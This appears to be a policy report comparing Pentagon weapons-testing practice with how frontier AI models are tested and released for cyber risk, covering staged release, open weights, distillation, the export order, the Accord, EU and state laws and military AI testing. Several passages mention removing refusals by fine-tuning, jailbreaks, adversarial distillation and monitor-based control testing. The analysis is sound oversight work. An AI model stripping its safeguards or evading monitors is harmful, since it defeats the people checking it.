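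Vetted defenders use the model on real systems, so their results are more operationally representative than those from a cyber range, but few of them will behave like criminals. If 200 vetted organisations use a model for a year, none misuses it, and the developer would have noticed any misuse, the 95% upper bound on the share of such organisations that would misuse it is about 1.5%. That bound applies only to organisations that pass the same vetting, not to the general public.

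The Pentagon also has independent testers run early production units against a realistic opponent in an operational test. Limited release of an AI model does not automatically include independent testers or a realistic opponent, though criminals may act as the opponent. Anthropic reports that some groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and programmes for trusted users. If a developer notices these attempts, it can learn from them whether its access controls work. It could also test the controls deliberately by hiring a red team to steal a vetted customer's credentials, with that customer's agreement, and measuring how long it takes to cut off the team's access.

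Limited release also lets the developer tighten the filters or withdraw access before the public has the model, if customers' results show that it is more dangerous than expected.

### Models with downloadable weights

This kind of monitoring works only if the developer, or a company working with it, runs the model. Once people can download a model's weights, they can run it on their own computers without going through the developer's filters. The developer then has no record of what they do and no account to ban. Users can also train the model further to remove its refusals.

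Recall is impossible for a similar reason. A military software team can roll back a faulty update on the systems it controls. The developer of a downloadable model can publish a safer version and stop offering the original, but people who already have the original can keep using it.

Companies that host such a model for others can still monitor their own customers, and investigators may find traces of it after an attack. But an attacker can avoid a host's monitoring by running the model privately, so these sources are likely to miss some of the most careful users.

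Follow-on testing remains possible after a developer releases a model's weights, because anyone can download the model and test it, as AISI planned to do with Kimi K3. The results could help defenders prepare, but nobody could use them to fix every copy in use. If somebody later finds a better harness or training method, all existing copies can become more capable. Testers therefore need a larger safety margin before release, with generous computing budgets and some attempts to improve the model through further training.

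Keeping the weights private does not fully prevent this problem. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first seen in early July 2026, that extracted the protected reasoning its models produce while working through a task. OpenAI considers the activity consistent with adversarial distillation, in which people use one model's output without permission to train another. Anthropic also found one case of illicit distillation involving its Fable or Mythos models. Both companies could detect the extraction because it happened on their own services, but they would not be able to observe attacks carried out with a model trained on the extracted output.

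## Who decides on release, and proposals to adopt the split

Full-rate production of a major Pentagon weapon has to wait for the operational test report that section 4171 requires. No US law makes a company hold back an AI model until an independent tester has reported on it. Several institutions can still delay, restrict or undo a release, but they act on very different evidence.

| Who | Power over a release | Evidence | Position in early December 2026 |
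|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Delay, restrict or cancel it | Its own tests, against thresholds it wrote | Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models |
| Federal review under the June executive order | Ask for access up to 30 days before release | Classified cyber benchmarks | Voluntary; the White House had not published the framework by mid-October |
| US Commerce Department | Demand an export licence | Not tied to any test result | Used against Anthropic in June; lawyers dispute the legal basis |
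| European Commission | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | The developer's documents and the Commission's own evaluations | Enforcement powers began in August 2026 |
| California | Fine the developer | Published safety frameworks, release reports and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | None | Not yet specified | Companies have until 31 December to hire them |

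### A developer that restrained itself

In most cases the developer decides whether to release a model. Its framework can lead to real restrictions, as OpenAI's did with GPT-6 Astra, but the developer writes the framework and can change it.

In November 2026, Anthropic went beyond its normal procedure. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

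The pretraining delay came before there was a model to test, so it could not have depended on a test result. The release pause is closer to the Pentagon's practice of holding back production until engineers have made a repair, although the AI company both makes the repair and judges whether it is good enough. The 14-day wait gives the company time to test a model before using it to help build its successors, which is a form of shifting left.

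Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and its competitors have not stopped. The estimate does not cover the release pause, which could matter more for cyber misuse because it keeps criminals from using the model.

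Anthropic took these steps without any legal duty and presumably at some commercial cost, which is some evidence that companies sometimes hold back voluntarily. But Anthropic can end the pause whenever it likes.

### A voluntary review and an export order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The results determine which models count as "covered frontier models". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes benchmarks run by the NSA and a government-managed review window before release.

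Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to allow for up to 30 days of government access. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the order set the period at 90 days.

This is the nearest US equivalent to an independent cyber test before a production decision, but outsiders know little about it. The administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in mid-October that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who could see it.

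There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could train its model on a published benchmark and attackers might learn from it. The Pentagon likewise keeps its metrics for offensive cyber tools on a restricted website. But the laws on who must test a major weapon, and which decision must wait for the report, are public. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations asked for the same kind of information about the White House framework, including its standards, requirements and structure. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some details, but warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

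The order says that it does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). Ten days after the President signed the order, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to deny foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone.

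The legal basis for this is doubtful. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, the Department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to all foreign nationals. It also had to treat access to a model as an export. Someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer, not the model's weights, and under the Department's own 2016 rule, potential access to a technology does not count as a release. The Department could reply that users can partly copy a model by training another on its answers. But the export rules do not treat a compiled program as a release of its source code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the code. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

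The evidence behind the order seems to have been thin. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a jailbreak report from Amazon apparently prompted the order, and the government used no formal testing process or agreed threshold. A jailbreak report can reveal a serious fault in a filter, but it is a single finding about one safeguard and does not measure how often an attacker would get through or how much damage would follow.

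OpenAI released GPT-5.6 next, on 26 June, but limited it to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The government cleared a broad launch twelve days later. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning advocacy group, considers the two cases together to be licensing in all but name. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion, although it was written before the government cleared the broad launch.

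Just Security points out that a compulsory permit system would need either existing statutory authority or a new law, and that courts would quickly block one that had neither. That protects a company that refuses to wait, but a court would have very little to review if the company agreed to, perhaps because it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

Wide release of GPT-5.6 waited for a government decision, as it would in defence, but no one published a report on the evidence. For major weapons, Congress receives the Director's findings even when the Secretary disagrees with them.

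### What the Accord adds

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the signing to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

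The Accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies accepted those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

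The auditors will therefore be in place a month before the standards they might be expected to audit against. They may also check procedures rather than test safeguards. An auditor can confirm that a company has a misuse filter and follows its own procedure for updating it without trying to get past the filter. Defence contracts had the same weakness when they required only an authorization to operate.

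An auditor could also commission attacks on the safeguards, and the Accord would be much more useful if the January standards required that. Even then, a developer would not have to wait for the result before releasing a model.

### Rules in Europe and the states

The EU's AI Act (2024) comes closer to giving a public authority power over release. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include those trained with the most computing power, must evaluate them, test them adversarially, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself, with outside experts if it wishes, and can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

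A developer can release a model without the Commission's prior approval and face an evaluation afterwards. This is more like follow-on testing with a power of recall than a production decision. It could work well for a hosted model, but not for one with downloadable weights.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The state can fine developers up to $1 million per violation, but cannot make them delay a release for testing. New York's similar RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027.

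A federal law could override such rules. In June, the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress that would create a federal framework and temporarily pre-empt some state AI laws. The Center for American Progress mentions two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with frontier risks. It wants Congress to give the President temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

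Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the wording that would override some state laws.

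The burden of proof in such a law could matter as much as the tests. Suppose Congress set a limit of 50% on a model's success rate in a certain attack, and the model succeeded in three of ten runs. Ten runs are too few to show whether the true rate is above or below the limit. The release would go ahead if the government had to prove that the model exceeded the limit, but would wait for more runs if the developer had to prove that it did not. Section 4171 avoids this problem by delaying production until a report exists, whatever it concludes.

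### Proposals for AI that the military buys

The published proposals that use the defence split mostly concern AI bought by the military. This market is growing fast. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their products on its classified networks.

*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) proposes that the military and intelligence agencies begin with developmental testing in a controlled environment. Only models that seem reliable and controllable there would go on to operational testing, which would start with low-stakes work, such as document automation, using unclassified information and few permissions. Testers would then gradually move the model to more sensitive work.

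If a model did something worrying during operational testing, testers would send that behaviour back to developmental testing. For example, a simpler model might monitor the work and flag a suspicious output. Testers would then stop the test, save the record up to that point and run thousands of simulations from it to see what the model might have done next. This is safer than letting the model continue on a live network, and it provides far more data than a single incident.

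The weak point is the assumption that behaviour in low-stakes work is a useful guide to behaviour in high-stakes work. A model that only formats documents has little opportunity to misuse a powerful permission. Testers would need to treat each new permission as a new test article, and not take a good record at one level as proof that the next is safe.

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether current test methods suit AI agents that help commanders plan and direct operations. They screened 26 documents, mostly from US, UK and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices covering three stages of a system's life. They organise their findings by the assumptions behind the methods. The table sorts the main findings by the stage they affect most.

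| Stage | Common assumption | Why agents weaken it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a component | Testers can group similar behaviours and try one from each group; repeated runs are independent | Each step affects the next, and an agent chooses many of its own inputs | Two proposals to move a unit look alike, but one leaves the main attack unprotected an hour before it starts |
| Testing the integrated system | Testers know all the connections, and results for the parts remain valid for the whole | Agents can add tools and other agents, and pass each other text they have just generated | A supply plan and a strike plan are each sound, but assume different timetables |
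| Monitoring after deployment | Test results remain valid until somebody declares a change | An agent's memory can change its behaviour without a new software version | An officer coming on duty inherits the system's guesses mixed with real observations |

Richard and colleagues conclude that tests can satisfy every formal requirement and still fail to justify trust in a system once it is in use. They think testers can support narrower claims, such as that an agent is reliable in one defined role. They also want the fielding decision to become "a continuing act", in which evidence expires and a named person is responsible for renewing it.

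They inferred most of these problems from descriptions of methods and agents, without running any tests, and classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. But cyber evaluations support at least two of their points. The runs in AISI's July tests were not independent, and OpenAI's always-on agents turned an already tested model into a new test article.

Procurement rules can also hinder good testing. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) traced a hypothetical AI targeting programme through the Pentagon's rules for acquiring software and compared it with an ordinary flight-planning program. Of the five areas of guidance they rated, only testing had direct, usable instructions for AI, and the AI-specific parts were in supplementary documents. A programme office that overlooked those documents might test the targeting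 model as if it always gave the same output for the same input.

The guidance for systems after delivery was weaker. It did not clearly define when falling performance should trigger retraining, or require a record connecting each release to its data, model weights and settings. Without that record, testers cannot be sure that the system in the field is the one they tested. One analyst made all the ratings. The study covered only the planning phase, so it identifies gaps in the written rules rather than failures in real programmes.

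None of these three works would give anyone power over a public release. A military buyer can refuse a product, limit its permissions or stop using it, but that would not stop a criminal from using the same company's public model. If secrecy rules allowed military testers to tell the developer about a fault they found, the developer might fix its public product too.

The EU's AI Act and California's law cover public releases but do not distinguish developmental from operational tests. The federal framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether it makes this distinction.

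### Whether tests can keep up with releases

AI models change much faster than the Pentagon normally tests weapons. Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 between June and November 2026. The Pentagon's test agencies could not keep up with changes to Cyber Command's attack systems. A six-month test would often produce a report on a model its developer had already replaced.

However, cyber tests of AI can run in parallel, unlike an infantry exercise. At a day per run, the 59 failures needed to put the upper bound below 5% would take about two months on one range but three days on 20 copies. The slow parts are building and validating the range, arranging realistic defenders and investigating odd results. Testers can do much of the work on the range and defenders before the model arrives, so 30 days could be enough for a useful test, though perhaps not for a thorough one.

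Short tests after each update would help between full tests, provided they include enough runs. Suppose testers repeat a standard attack 20 times after each update and order a full test if at least nine runs succeed. If an update raises the true success rate from 30% to 50%, they will miss the change about 25% of the time. If the rate stays at 30%, they will order an unnecessary full test about 11% of the time. With 60 runs and a threshold of 24 successes, these error rates fall to about 5% and 6%.

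Testers also have to choose the right baseline. If they order a full test only when a model's success rate has risen by more than ten percentage points since the last release, five updates of eight points each could raise that rate from 20% to 60% without triggering one. Comparing each update with the last fully tested version would trigger a full test at the second update.

Staged release gives testers more time without keeping the model from everyone. A developer could give vetted defenders access while independent testers ran whole attacks against the protected product, and hold the wider release until the testers had reported. A prepared team could do a fair number of runs in the twelve days between GPT-5.6's limited preview and its clearance.

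A US rule that made American companies wait would not stop foreign competitors from releasing their models. Moonshot, for example, planned to publish Kimi K3's weights eleven days after launching the model. The case for delaying a closed American model is weaker if an equally capable open model is already available. So far, the open models that AISI has compared have been some months behind closed ones, so a short delay could still do some good.

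### A model without a single mission

A general-purpose model has no mission of its own. One customer may use it to write invoices and another to look for vulnerabilities, so a critic can fairly ask what an operational test of it would measure.

The Pentagon deals with a milder form of this problem by adapting its test considerations to each cyber tool's mission and hazards. Testers of a public model could similarly tailor tests to a few attacks that they have particular reason to fear. In one, an extortionist with an ordinary account might attack a medium-sized company. In another, a spy with stolen weights might attack a power utility. Each test would have its own users, defenders, safeguards and definition of success.

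For a military buyer, naming the mission also limits the risk, because commanders can forbid any other use. A developer that releases a model to the public has much less control, since criminals will not keep to the missions that testers chose. The tests would therefore have to include some of the worst plausible attacks, and the results would apply only to attacks reasonably like those. More testing can reduce this limitation but not remove it. The results would still be better evidence than a general cyber score, which does not show who could attack whom.

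### Finding the testers and paying for them

Independent tests need experts and enough time with the model, and even the Pentagon struggles to find the experts. The June order gave no role to CAISI, and a Commerce Department spokesperson declined to tell Axios' *AI+ Government* why. The same newsletter quotes an argument that the government needs more capacity to check AI companies' claims, because the companies have economic reasons to advertise how powerful their models are.

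The government could hire more testers, but it would have to compete with AI companies for them. It could also borrow expertise from nonprofits and contractors. Companies have already given embedded outside evaluators better access, but they can withdraw it. A law guaranteeing access would solve this problem more reliably than a larger budget.

Some critics would say that a separate operational test only repeats the developer's work, and they would be partly right. A government team does not need to rerun all 410 ExploitBench attempts if it can read the logs, confirm which model version the developer used and repeat a sample. The team should spend its time on questions that the developer's tests leave open, such as how the model performs against defenders who can respond.

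Integrated testing would reduce the duplication further, because the same range test would show the developer which filters failed and the government how often an attacker completed the mission. A third party should check the sensors, since the developer and the government would both rely on them.

Computing is unlikely to be the main cost. At Mythos 5.2's list price, 59 runs of 100 million tokens each would cost between about $47,000 and $236,000. A developer could easily pay that, but the money should go through a public body or a common fund, so that testers do not depend on the company whose release they might delay.
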